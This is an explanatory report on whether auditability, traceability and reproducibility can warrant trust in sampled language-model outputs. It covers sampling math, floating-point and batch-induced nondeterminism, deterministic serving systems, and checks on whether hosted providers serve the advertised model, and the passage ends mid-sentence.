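# Can trust in probabilistic AI systems be established through auditability, traceability and reproducibility?

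## Sampled outputs and the properties said to support trust

A probabilistic AI system assigns a probability to each of several possible outputs and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work this way, so the same request can produce different answers. Engineers, regulators and philosophers disagree about what, if anything, could justify relying on such a system. The properties they most often propose are auditability, traceability and reproducibility. Roughly, a system is auditable if outsiders can examine it, traceable if they can follow an output back to whatever produced it, and reproducible if it does the same thing again on request.

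A shop might use a language model to decide refund requests. A customer returns a kettle that failed after five weeks and includes a photo and a receipt. The model generates a refusal, and the customer disputes it. The shop answers that it logged everything and can reproduce the result. How much this should persuade the customer depends on how the model produced the refusal and on what logs and reruns can show.

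### How a model draws an answer

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a raw score, the logit, for each token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which spreads the probabilities out when raised and concentrates them when lowered. Suppose only three tokens are possible at the point in the reply where the verdict on the kettle appears: "refuse" with a logit of 2, "approve" with 1, and "refer", which passes the case to a member of staff, with 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the exponents to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities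 become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 produces "refuse", one between 0.67 and 0.91 produces "approve", and a higher one produces "refer". Reusing the same seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, repeats the same draws.

| Temperature | Refuse | Approve | Refer | Chance that two separate runs agree |
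|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The last column is the sum of the squared probabilities, and rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more than one. The row for zero is a convention, since the formula cannot divide by zero: the software simply takes the top-scoring token. (Even then identical requests can get different answers in practice, because tiny rounding differences on the server can tip a close call.)

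A low temperature makes the verdict more repeatable but does not make it more correct. If the shop owes this customer a refund, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the chance of a wrongful refusal from 67% to 100%.

In practice, a verdict seldom depends on a single token. Many current models write out long reasoning first, and each sampled token changes the logits for the next. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. The probability of a refusal is the sum of the probabilities of every possible reply that ends in one. Nobody can compute that sum directly for a model of any substantial size, so the practical way to estimate it is to run the request many times and count the refusals.

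The shop may also have no control over the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the temperature setting and the options that return token probabilities whenever a model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra always does. The shop therefore could not read off the 0.67. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave the temperature out. For the previous version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page says the temperature must be 1.0 or unset. For a shop that rents one of these models, the row for temperature 1 is the realistic one.

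### What each property would give the customer

Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can get the records and access needed to examine a system and reach a supported finding. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes it from transparency, which means that information about the system is available, and from explainability, which means that people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. A system can lack both and still be auditable if an independent examiner can test it against a stated standard. For the customer with the kettle, auditability means that an ombudsman or a court's expert could investigate the refusal without relying on the shop's account. An auditable system may never have been audited, and it could fail an audit.

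Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to the inputs, model version, data, steps and people behind it. The customer could use it to learn whether the photo reached the model, which version of the returns policy the prompt contained, and whether an employee took part in the decision. Some of this information may be missing. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, these models never return their raw reasoning text. The shop gets a readable summary or an empty field, so its records cannot include the raw reasoning behind the decision.

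Reproducibility needs more care, because the word covers at least three properties.

*Exact reproducibility* holds when running the same request again gives the same output, token for token or bit for bit. If an independent expert replays the request and gets an identical refusal letter, the customer has good reason to believe that the system produced the letter on file. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Luv Verma, 2026) lists what an engineer must record for such a replay, including the versions of the model and its software, the exact bytes of the prompt, the hardware, the contents of the cache, the other requests in the same batch and the state of the random-number generator. Recording everything on the list doesn't guarantee a match, but it makes a mismatch possible to diagnose. A shop that reaches its model over the internet will have few of these records, and the customer would then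 learn very little from a failed replay, since it could fail whether the log was genuine or forged.

*Distributional reproducibility* holds when repeated runs give outputs with the same probabilities, though single outputs differ. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that this should matter more than exact repetition, because a language model defines a distribution over outputs and a single fixed answer hides it. The refund case supports them on that point, since an exact replay repeats the refusal without showing that about one draw in four would have approved the refund. A hundred fresh runs would estimate the chance of refusal to within about nine percentage points either way. But the choice is less stark than the paper suggests, because a shop that runs its own model can record the seed to replay one decision and vary the seed to learn the odds. Joshi and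 colleagues also grant that bit-for-bit repetition is valuable for debugging and for some audits.

*Outcome consistency* holds when repeated runs of a task end in the same result, whatever the wording. A hundred refusal letters, each phrased differently, are consistent in this sense. Variation in the result is often what a customer cares about. Chien and Danks (2025) argue in *Trustworthiness in Stochastic Systems* that randomness need not threaten trust when it falls below the level of detail that matters to the user, as the differences in phrasing do here.

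A system can easily have distributional reproducibility without outcome consistency. In the kettle example at temperature 1, the probabilities can be exactly the same next month as today, while two runs of the same request agree only about half the time. A customer who learned this would have a fair complaint even if the refusal was correct, because an identical request might well have been granted.

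Writers don't agree on these names. Luv Verma distinguishes statistical reproducibility, where average scores agree within a stated interval; task-level reproducibility, where scores stay within a stated tolerance after a software change; and bitwise replay. Only bitwise replay closely matches a term above, because average scores can hold steady while individual verdicts change. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), a study of questions about H5N1 bird flu, "repeatability" means that answers to one prompt are similar in meaning, and "reproducibility" means that they remain similar when the researchers word the question in five different ways. A supplier that advertises a reproducible system might therefore be promising identical bytes or only similar answers, so the customer has to ask which.

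### Four claims that people run together

When the shop tells the customer that it logged the decision and can reproduce it, the customer may take this as a defence of the decision. At least four claims are involved, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

One claim is that a particular model received the photo, the receipt and the policy on a particular date and returned the refusal. Records and tracing provide evidence about this claim, and a successful exact replay corroborates it.

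Only reruns can show whether the same request would meet the same refusal again. The answer depends on whether "the same" means the same wording, the same decision or the same probability of refusal.

*It was right* means that the refusal fits the shop's terms, the law and the facts about the kettle. No number of reruns can establish this, because the standard lies outside the model. Records help indirectly. If the trace shows that the prompt contained last year's policy, somebody can compare it with the current one and find the mistake.

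The claim "*It will be right next time*" covers requests that nobody has sent yet, such as one from a customer with a toaster and a blurred receipt. It is a claim about a failure rate, the probability that one use of the system, drawn from a stated range of uses, fails by a stated definition. Exact reproducibility concerns the same request, so strictly speaking it provides no information about a new one.

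Luv Verma's measurements show that a model's outputs can change often while its average accuracy barely moves. Verma gave three small open models five sets of 200 school mathematics problems, with each model always choosing the top-scoring token. The two test conditions differed only in prefix caching, which lets the server reuse earlier computation when prompts share an opening. On average, this change altered the generated text for 34 to 47% of the problems, depending on the model, but average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Between 1.1 and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and between 1.1 and 2.9% went from wrong to right. The rates for refund decisions could be quite different, but if they were similar, one or two customers in every hundred would receive a wrong decision because of a server setting, and a shop that monitored only average accuracy would not notice.

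### Warranted trust and where it can fail

Trust here means willingness to depend on a system. It is warranted when it is based on good evidence that the system will do what the person relies on it to do.

On this definition, the most important claim is that the system will be right next time, and the other claims matter as far as they support it. The evidence need not show that the system is always right. Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning*, observe that people sensibly rely on weather forecasts and doctors even though they know both are sometimes wrong. Their own forecast of the 2020 US presidential election predicted the winner correctly in 48 of 50 states, and the national margins fell within its 90% intervals, but Biden did worse than predicted in almost every state.

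Broderick and colleagues identify where trust in a statistical analysis can break down. An analyst starts from a real-world goal, narrows it to a particular set of data, states a mathematical problem, chooses an algorithm to solve it and runs that algorithm in code. Something can go wrong at each step. They had election forecasts and economic studies in mind, but their account fits the refund system well enough.

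The shop's goal is to refund the people it owes, but its data is a file of past staff decisions, which may have been made under an older policy and cover only customers who wrote in. One of the paper's case studies has the same gap between data and goal. It combined trials of microcredit (small loans in developing countries) from seven countries, while policymakers wanted to know what such loans would do in other places and later years.

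The mathematical problem comes next. The shop might tune its system to match the staff's decisions as often as possible. That treats a wrongful refusal and an over-generous refund as equally bad, though the customer with the kettle would consider the refusal worse. In the microcredit study, the analysts estimated an average effect, which can be positive even when few borrowers gain and some lose.

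The algorithm may then fail to solve the problem as stated. Broderick and colleagues used a sampling method that converges on the exact answer given enough time, but there is usually no computable bound on the error of a finite run. In the refund system, the algorithms include the training procedure and the random draw, and at temperature 1 the draw will sometimes select the verdict whose probability is 0.09.

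Last, the code may not do what the algorithm requires. Luv Verma scored one fixed set of answers to 1,319 mathematics problems using three rules for finding the final answer in the text. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 90% depending on the rule. A shop that uses software to extract refund decisions from free-form replies runs the same risk. The software could record a refusal when the reply approved the refund, and a faulty rule would repeat that error on every rerun.

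Broderick and colleagues place reproducibility at this bottom step and define it as getting identical results from the same data and code. A matching rerun shows that the code and settings on file produce the reported result, and it lets other people test whether the algorithm ran as described. Exact repetition therefore mainly tests the algorithm and the code. It does not test whether the shop chose a sensible mathematical problem or whether its old decisions resemble the next customer's case.

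Reproducibility can help with those questions indirectly, by letting more people examine the work. The election forecasters published their data and code, and outsiders who ran the analysis found conceptual errors in the model as well as bugs. But somebody had to do more than rerun the original code. Broderick and colleagues tested the microcredit analysis by leaving out small parts of the data, and found that its average effects were sensitive to the loss of less than 1% of it.

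## Why identical requests get different answers, and how they can be made to match

Even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw, a refund system often sends the kettle customer different letters in response to the same request. The letters differ because of rounding error, which varies with how many other requests the server is handling at that moment.

### Rounding and the order of addition

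Language models do arithmetic in floating point, a format that stores each number as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent for scale. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, illustrates the format with decimals of three significant digits. At that precision 1004 rounds to 1000, so (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000. Adding the 4s first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010.

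Real formats are binary but behave the same way. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format with seven binary digits after the leading 1, and the next number it can hold above 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders. BF16 gives 1.0078 when the two small numbers are added first, but exactly 1 when the 1 is added second. FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 digits after the leading 1, gives the same answer both ways, but the order in which it adds 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 still changes the last digits.

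Each logit is the result of a long series of sums like these, many with thousands of terms. Changing the order of addition changes the logits slightly.

### From a busy server to a different letter

These models run on chips called GPUs, which execute small programs called kernels. Each kernel performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. To keep the GPUs busy, a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, which grows and shrinks as requests arrive and finish.

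Yuan and colleagues attribute the change in order to the scheduling of parallel threads inside the chip, a common explanation, but Thinking Machines argues that this misses the main cause. Its test program multiplies the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and gets identical bits each time, and the computation of a reply normally contains no operation whose order depends on which thread finishes first. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would produce the same outputs, but a customer controls only one of those requests. Yuan and colleagues' measurements fit this account fairly well, since their outputs changed when they varied the batch size and the number and type of GPUs.

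Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, show how batch size affects the arithmetic. Suppose a kernel must add four numbers for each request, on a chip with two processors. When the kettle request is alone on the server, the kernel splits its numbers between the processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests in the batch, there is enough work to give each processor whole requests, so the kernel adds each request's numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. If the kettle request's numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and each sum is rounded to three significant digits, the total is 1010 when the request runs alone and 1000 when it runs in the batch of four.

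Errors of this kind in a real model are tiny and usually don't change which token scores highest, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two runs of the same question. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the second run continued with a different word.

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how often this happens. They compared replies that five open models generated in batches with reference replies, and counted only the positions before the two texts had parted. The token changed at between 0.3% and 1.3% of steps. That sounds rare, but a reply has many steps. At a rate of 0.5%, and if the changes were independent, a reply of 200 tokens would come through intact about 37% of the time and one of 1,000 tokens less than 1% of the time.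 (They aren't really independent, since they cluster where tokens are nearly tied, so this is only a rough guide.)

Once one token changes, the model is continuing a different text, so the replies soon differ in other places too. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, generated 350 replies of 512 tokens one at a time, then generated them again on a server under load. The two versions of a reply typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

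In the best-known demonstration, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 replies began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was harmless in itself.

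In the kettle example, "refuse" led "approve" by 0.67 to 0.24, and rounding is very unlikely to reverse a lead that large directly. It is more likely to affect the verdict through the reasoning the model writes first. A different word early in that reasoning could change how the model treats the receipt, giving "approve" a clear lead by the time the model reaches the verdict.

In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often the changes affect the final answer. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero under three levels of server load. For Qwen3-30B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Each model's overall accuracy changed by at most about 0.3 percentage points. Luv Verma's prefix-caching test also found that individual answers varied while averages stayed steady.

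Using a temperature above zero and a fixed seed does not avoid the problem. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) batched test questions with other questions on four models and recorded how the token probabilities changed. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed significantly, while those near 0 or 1 changed much less. A refusal with a probability of 0.67 falls in the sensitive range. If the seed produces a draw of 0.668, the model refuses when the probability is 0.67 but approves when rounding has lowered it to 0.66. A shift of one percentage point would change about one verdict in a hundred, even if every seed were recorded. It would hardly affect distributional reproducibility, because the chance of a refusal would still be about two in three.

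### The effect on test scores

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues ran four open models on five mathematics and coding tests at temperature zero. They repeated each test on each model in twelve settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32.

The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Across the twelve settings, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. People often quote the BF16 figure as a variation of "up to 9%", which understates the spread, because twelve scores with that standard deviation must include two that are at least 17 points apart.

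However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points and a few changed answers can shift the score a lot. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. A lead of a few points from a single run on a 30-problem test may therefore come from the choice of batch size, but these results don't show that server settings routinely reduce a model's ability by a tenth.

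The texts changed far more than the scores did. For this model in BF16, replies to more than 90% of the MATH500 problems diverged somewhere across the twelve settings, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Reasoning models are especially prone to this because they write long texts, which gives rounding more chances to change a token, and because their two most likely tokens often have very close probabilities.

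Yuan and colleagues recommend that researchers with enough resources sample each problem many times at a temperature above zero and report the average with error bars. For the small DeepSeek model on AIME, increasing the samples per problem from 16 to 64 reduced the standard deviation between settings from 1.7 points to 0.4. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for researchers who run each problem once at temperature zero.

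### Fixing the order of addition

FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged. But LayerCast only makes the rounding errors smaller. The order of addition still changes, which can change the token the model chooses when the top two have nearly equal scores.

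Batch-invariant kernels remove the cause by dividing up and adding a request's numbers in the same way whatever else is in the batch. In the four-number example, such a kernel would always compute (a + b) + (c + d), even on a busy server where splitting the row has no benefit. If every kernel involved is batch-invariant, the whole reply does not depend on which other requests share the batch.

To make the outputs match, Thinking Machines had to rewrite three operations: normalisation, matrix multiplication, and attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. Attention was the hardest. A server may process a long prompt in one go or in pieces, and it may reuse stored results from an earlier request. It also divides the earlier tokens among processors for speed. If it divides 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 today and five parts of 200 tomorrow, the order of addition changes. Thinking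 Machines fixed the size of each part and let the number vary, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. With all three operations rewritten, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical.

The deterministic software was slower. A test job of 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel.

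vLLM and SGLang, the two open-source programs that many companies use to serve models, have since added modes of this kind. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation still labels the mode beta. An operator can turn it on with a single setting on supported NVIDIA, AMD or Intel chips. The developers list the models on which they have validated it and warn that it may reduce performance.

Gond and colleagues object that such a mode slows down everyone using the server. Their system generated 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests and 931 when an eleventh was added. If the eleventh request needed a repeatable answer, SGLang had to switch the whole batch to its deterministic mode, and the total fell to 415 tokens per second.

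### Recovering the speed

LLM-42, the system Gond and colleagues built, lets the server generate tokens quickly and checks them afterwards. It relies on most kernels adding numbers in the same order whenever the batch has the same shape. The server first processes the prompt in a repeatable way and produces one reliable token, then generates several more at full speed in whatever batch is convenient. A checking pass runs the same model over those tokens in a fixed-size window, with padding if necessary. The server keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the checking pass, discards the rest and continues from there. It also overwrites the intermediate results it stored during fast generation, because small errors in them could affect later tokens. The customer sees only tokens that have passed the check.

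In one test of LLM-42, more than half of the requests needed no correction. The worst reported case used scientific articles as prompts and flagged every request as needing a repeatable answer. Its 4,096 requests caused 3,351 corrections, and the server recomputed 11% of the tokens. The extra computation is mainly for flagged requests, so a shop could flag refund decisions but not product descriptions. In the test with eleven requests, one of which was flagged, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

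The checking pass determines which answer counts as the repeatable one. That answer is no more likely to be right than the fast pass's answer, since both passes run the same model faithfully, with different rounding.

Chu and colleagues try to reduce the checking further with MarginGate, which calls the checker only when the two leading logits are close. On Llama 3.1 8B, it checked 18.56% of steps, and every reply they tested still matched its reference. The small DeepSeek reasoning model required checking 49.5% of steps. About a tenth of the changed tokens in that model were outside the top 50 candidates, which is inconsistent with a near tie between two tokens. MarginGate also provides weaker assurance than LLM-42 because its operators choose the threshold by experiment on a calibration set. A token could still change on an untested prompt even when the gap between the logits is above the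 threshold.

CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels and controls the batch instead. It processes each prompt by itself, so other requests can't affect that stage. While generating replies, it keeps the batch at a fixed size, 256 in the experiments, and fills empty places with dummy entries. It ties the random-number generator to the request rather than to its place in the batch, so sampling with the same seed also gives the same result. CoRun produced between 15% and 324% more output per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It suits large jobs that keep the batch full. With one active request and more than 64 places to fill, it was slower than the batch-invariant mode, so a small shop with a few refund requests an hour would gain no speed from it.

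Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical argument for CoRun but tested it only lightly. They ran 32 prompts per model, alone and in a batch, and compared at most eight tokens of each reply, whereas Thinking Machines first saw replies diverge at token 103. However, they also required the chosen tokens' probabilities to match exactly, which would catch many small errors before they changed a word.

Xin and colleagues published a fourth approach, Detent, in November 2026. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Results vary because the serving software chooses kernels and sets their options according to the current batch, and two kernels that compute the same sum can round it differently. Detent analyses the program that makes this choice, finds the smallest set of values that must be held constant to stop the batch from affecting it, and fixes those values. For attention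 in Llama 3.1 70B, Detent needs to fix three of the program's 8,076 values. It then searches for the fastest settings still allowed for the traffic the operator expects.

Tuned in this way, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard software. The deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Xin and colleagues adapted LLM-42 to their version of SGLang. In live serving, it was slower than Detent even when only 2% of requests needed repeatable answers. On batches of long scientific articles, it was up to 2.6% faster than Detent when at most 20% of requests needed repeatable answers.

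Random sampling was also repeatable. Xin and colleagues generated 512 replies at temperature 1 with recorded seeds, and all 512 repeated bit for bit when other requests shared the server.

Detent's replies do not depend on the load, but they can depend on the pinned settings, so those settings also need to be recorded. A shop that retuned its server in March might get a different letter if it replayed a February refusal with the new settings. Skipping the retuning can make the server slower. In one test, settings tuned for chat took 4.17 times as long per token on long documents as settings tuned for those documents.

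### A definition and a proof

Tests like these cover only the situations somebody thought to try. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (September 2026) set out to define what a deterministic serving system must do and then prove that theirs does it.

They begin by fixing a configuration: the model's weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that can affect a value. For a request $r$ in an execution $T$ of the system, $\mathrm{view}_r(T)$ is the list of logits and tokens that the request has received so far. The system is deterministic if, for any two executions under the same configuration and any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler,

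$$\mathrm{view}_{r_1}(T_1) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_1}(T_1)$$

Here $\preceq$ means "is the same as, or is an opening part of", so one execution may stop earlier than the other, but they must agree up to that point. Both the text and the logits must match, the logits to the last bit. The definition also covers sampling above temperature zero, because the sampler's starting state includes the seed. The condition must hold however other customers' requests, the timing and the state of the server's memory vary.

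The proof has two layers. The upper layer covers the serving engine, which schedules requests and stores intermediate results for reuse. It assumes each GPU operation is an unknown function that always gives the same output for the same input. Under that assumption, the proof checker Verus confirms that each step of the engine produces logits that depend only on the request's own tokens. The stored results are the main difficulty, because a request may reuse some left by an earlier request. Qin and colleagues therefore prove that every stored value equals what the system would get by recomputing it from scratch, and that each step of the engine keeps this true.

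The lower layer justifies the assumption about the GPU operations. For each kernel, a second program compares processing a request in an arbitrary batch with processing it alone, and proves that the kernel performs the same operations on the request in the same order either way. Together, the layers prove the result for whole replies. The engine's 14,043 lines of code needed 64,952 lines of proof.

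Qin and colleagues assume, without proving it, that the compiler, the GPU and the translation between the two layers work correctly. They also assume that certain intermediate values stay finite, which is not checked while the system runs. All 5,488 comparisons they ran on seven models matched bit for bit. Vosti, too, is slower than standard software. It is also slower than SGLang's deterministic mode, but it generates replies faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

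They ran the same comparisons on the production systems with two models. One test changed the other requests in the batch, and another changed how the server split a long prompt. A third compared logits from generating a reply token by token with logits from processing the finished reply in a single pass. The last compared a fresh computation with one that reused stored results. The table combines the four tests, and each entry is the number of comparisons, out of 784, in which every bit of the logits matched.

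| Software and mode | Attention kernel | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | FlashAttention 3 | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, standard | FlashAttention 3 | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic | FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | Triton | 784 | 784 |

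On Llama, three of the four production configurations matched completely. The fourth, SGLang with the Triton kernel, matched on only 3 of 384 pairs in the comparison between writing and reading, because it uses different numerical methods for the two. On Gemma, every production configuration had mismatches in all four tests.

Qin and colleagues traced some of the Gemma failures to the part of Gemma's attention that covers only a window of recent tokens. The FlashAttention kernel uses the length of the longest text in the whole batch to determine whether to apply that window, and it calculates differently depending on the result. So a long document from one customer can change the rounding in another customer's short request.

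These results are less serious than they may look. Qin and colleagues don't regard every mismatch as a bug, and a difference in the last bit of a logit usually doesn't change the text. The failure was on Gemma 3, which vLLM's developers don't list as a validated model, although they do list the Llama 3.1 series. Xin and colleagues found both engines' deterministic modes batch-invariant on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B. Still, an operator who switches on a deterministic mode should test it with the exact model and kernel in use.

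Vosti's definition explicitly excludes correctness. Qin and colleagues give the example of an engine that would satisfy the definition by assigning every token a score of zero and always returning the same token.

### One configuration at a time

Each of these guarantees holds only for one model on one configuration of software and hardware. Vosti runs on a single GPU, and its proof does not cover changes to the chip, number format or compiler. CoRun and Detent work across several GPUs, but changing the number of GPUs can change the output. An expert re-running a refusal to check which model produced it would need the same configuration or a test that tolerates small differences.

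Results are especially hard to match across different GPU models, because their matrix units round in different, undocumented ways. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, avoid those units and use only instructions whose results a published standard specifies to the last bit. They also make the order of addition depend only on the shape of the matrices. In seven test cases, their matrix multiplications gave identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA chip. LayerCast, in the same test, did not match across all three chips in any case, although its differences were so small that the text would usually have agreed. The new method covers the multiplications that make up most of a model's work, but attention and several smaller operations still use the standard code, whose results may differ between chips.

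Cooper and colleagues also found a much simpler cause of mismatches. Llama 3.2's prompt template inserts the current date, so when test runs went past midnight, supposedly identical requests contained different text. As a result, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs when they would otherwise have agreed. No kernel can fix this, so anyone who plans to replay a decision has to save the complete prompt as the model received it, including any text that software added. For an agent that consults websites or databases as it works, the record would also have to include whatever those returned.

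### What hosted services offer

A company that rents its model controls very little of the configuration. In its documentation on seeds, OpenAI says it will make a "best effort" to sample repeatably but does not guarantee the result. Each response includes a code, the system fingerprint, that identifies the configuration used. OpenAI says the fingerprint may change a few times a year because of updates on its side. When the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, OpenAI says outputs will "mostly be identical". But Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, tells customers that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match.

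OpenAI may be withdrawing even this limited offer. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that the company had marked the seed as deprecated in its Chat Completions interface and that the Responses interface had no seed setting. A seed would be of limited use anyway on a server without batch invariance, as the draw of 0.668 shows.

Model names are a separate problem, because some refer to different models at different times. OpenAI's *Changelog* for November 24, 2026 announces a new model behind the name "chat-latest" and says the company will keep updating it. OpenAI recommends the GPT-6.2 family for production use instead. A shop that used "chat-latest" for refunds could find that the name now refers to a different model from the one that refused the kettle claim.

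Choosing a fixed version solves this only until the provider retires it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company told developers on June 2, 2026, that it would remove its older GPT Image models on December 1. A refund dispute could last longer than those six months. Once the provider removes a hosted model, nobody outside the company can run the request again, however carefully the shop recorded it. A shop that runs an open model on its own machines can avoid this by keeping the weights, the software and a compatible chip for as long as customers can bring claims.

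## Checking which model produced an output

A shop that rents its model cannot see what the provider is running. The provider could substitute a cheaper model, or compress the advertised one by storing its weights in fewer bits, which saves memory but changes the logits. It could also run the right model with the wrong temperature or a garbled prompt by mistake. The customer with the kettle would probably get a fluent letter in every case.

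A single answer can't reveal the difference. Suppose the advertised model refuses the claim 67% of the time and a compressed copy refuses it 60% of the time. The advertised model is then only about 1.1 times as likely as the copy to produce a refusal, so one refusal is almost no evidence for either. If the shop only counted verdicts, it would need about 400 runs to tell the two models apart, with a 5% chance of accusing a faithful provider and a 10% chance of missing the copy.

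### Serving faults at Kimi K2's providers and at Anthropic

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests companies that sell access to Kimi K2, a model whose weights anyone can download. In November 2025, Moonshot sent each provider 4,000 requests and recorded whether each reply included a tool call, which is a request to run a program such as a search engine. It then compared the results with those of its own service. The comparison uses the F1 score, the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the provider's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the provider also made.

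For one version of the model, the provider Nebius scored 50.6% and Groq scored 69.5%. But Moonshot AI's own service averaged only 84% when the company retested it, because sampling varies from run to run. Moonshot therefore accepts any score above 80%. Six of the deployments that met this standard still produced malformed tool calls about a quarter of the time, while the official service produced none.

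Some of these faults were accidental. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer who ran the genuine Kimi K2 weights on vLLM and got 218 successful tool calls, against 1,286 from the official service. vLLM had dropped a setting without warning, so the prompt lacked the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead. After the developer and Moonshot fixed this and a second formatting error, successful calls rose to 1,007 and the F1 score reached 83.6%, about what the official service scores when compared with itself.

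Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the later model Kimi K2.6, attributes a significant portion of odd test scores to wrong sampling settings and calls differences between providers "widespread". The company now offers a fuller set of tests, including a long mathematics test that can detect damage from compression that is too small to show up in short tests. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so a small company is unlikely to run it every week.

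Anthropic took weeks to find three faults in 2025, even though it controls both its models and the software that serves them. The company's report *A postmortem of three recent issues* dates the first to August 5, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change on August 29 made this more common, and in the worst hour 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. A second fault, introduced on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

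Anthropic's own tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. An outside customer would have had even less evidence.

### Replaying the random draw

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) get much more evidence from each token by sharing the random seed. Their main method, Token-DiFR, compares a provider's text with the output of a reference implementation, a copy of the model and its software that the verifier trusts.

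It relies on a way of sampling called Gumbel-Max, which vLLM and many other serving programs use because it is fast on GPUs. For each token $i$, the software draws a random number $g_i$ from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. It multiplies this number by the temperature $T$, adds the result to the logit $z_i$, and picks the token with the highest total. Over many draws, this selects each token exactly as often as the softmax formula requires. The seed determines every $g_i$, so a verifier with the same seed can add the same noise to its own logits:

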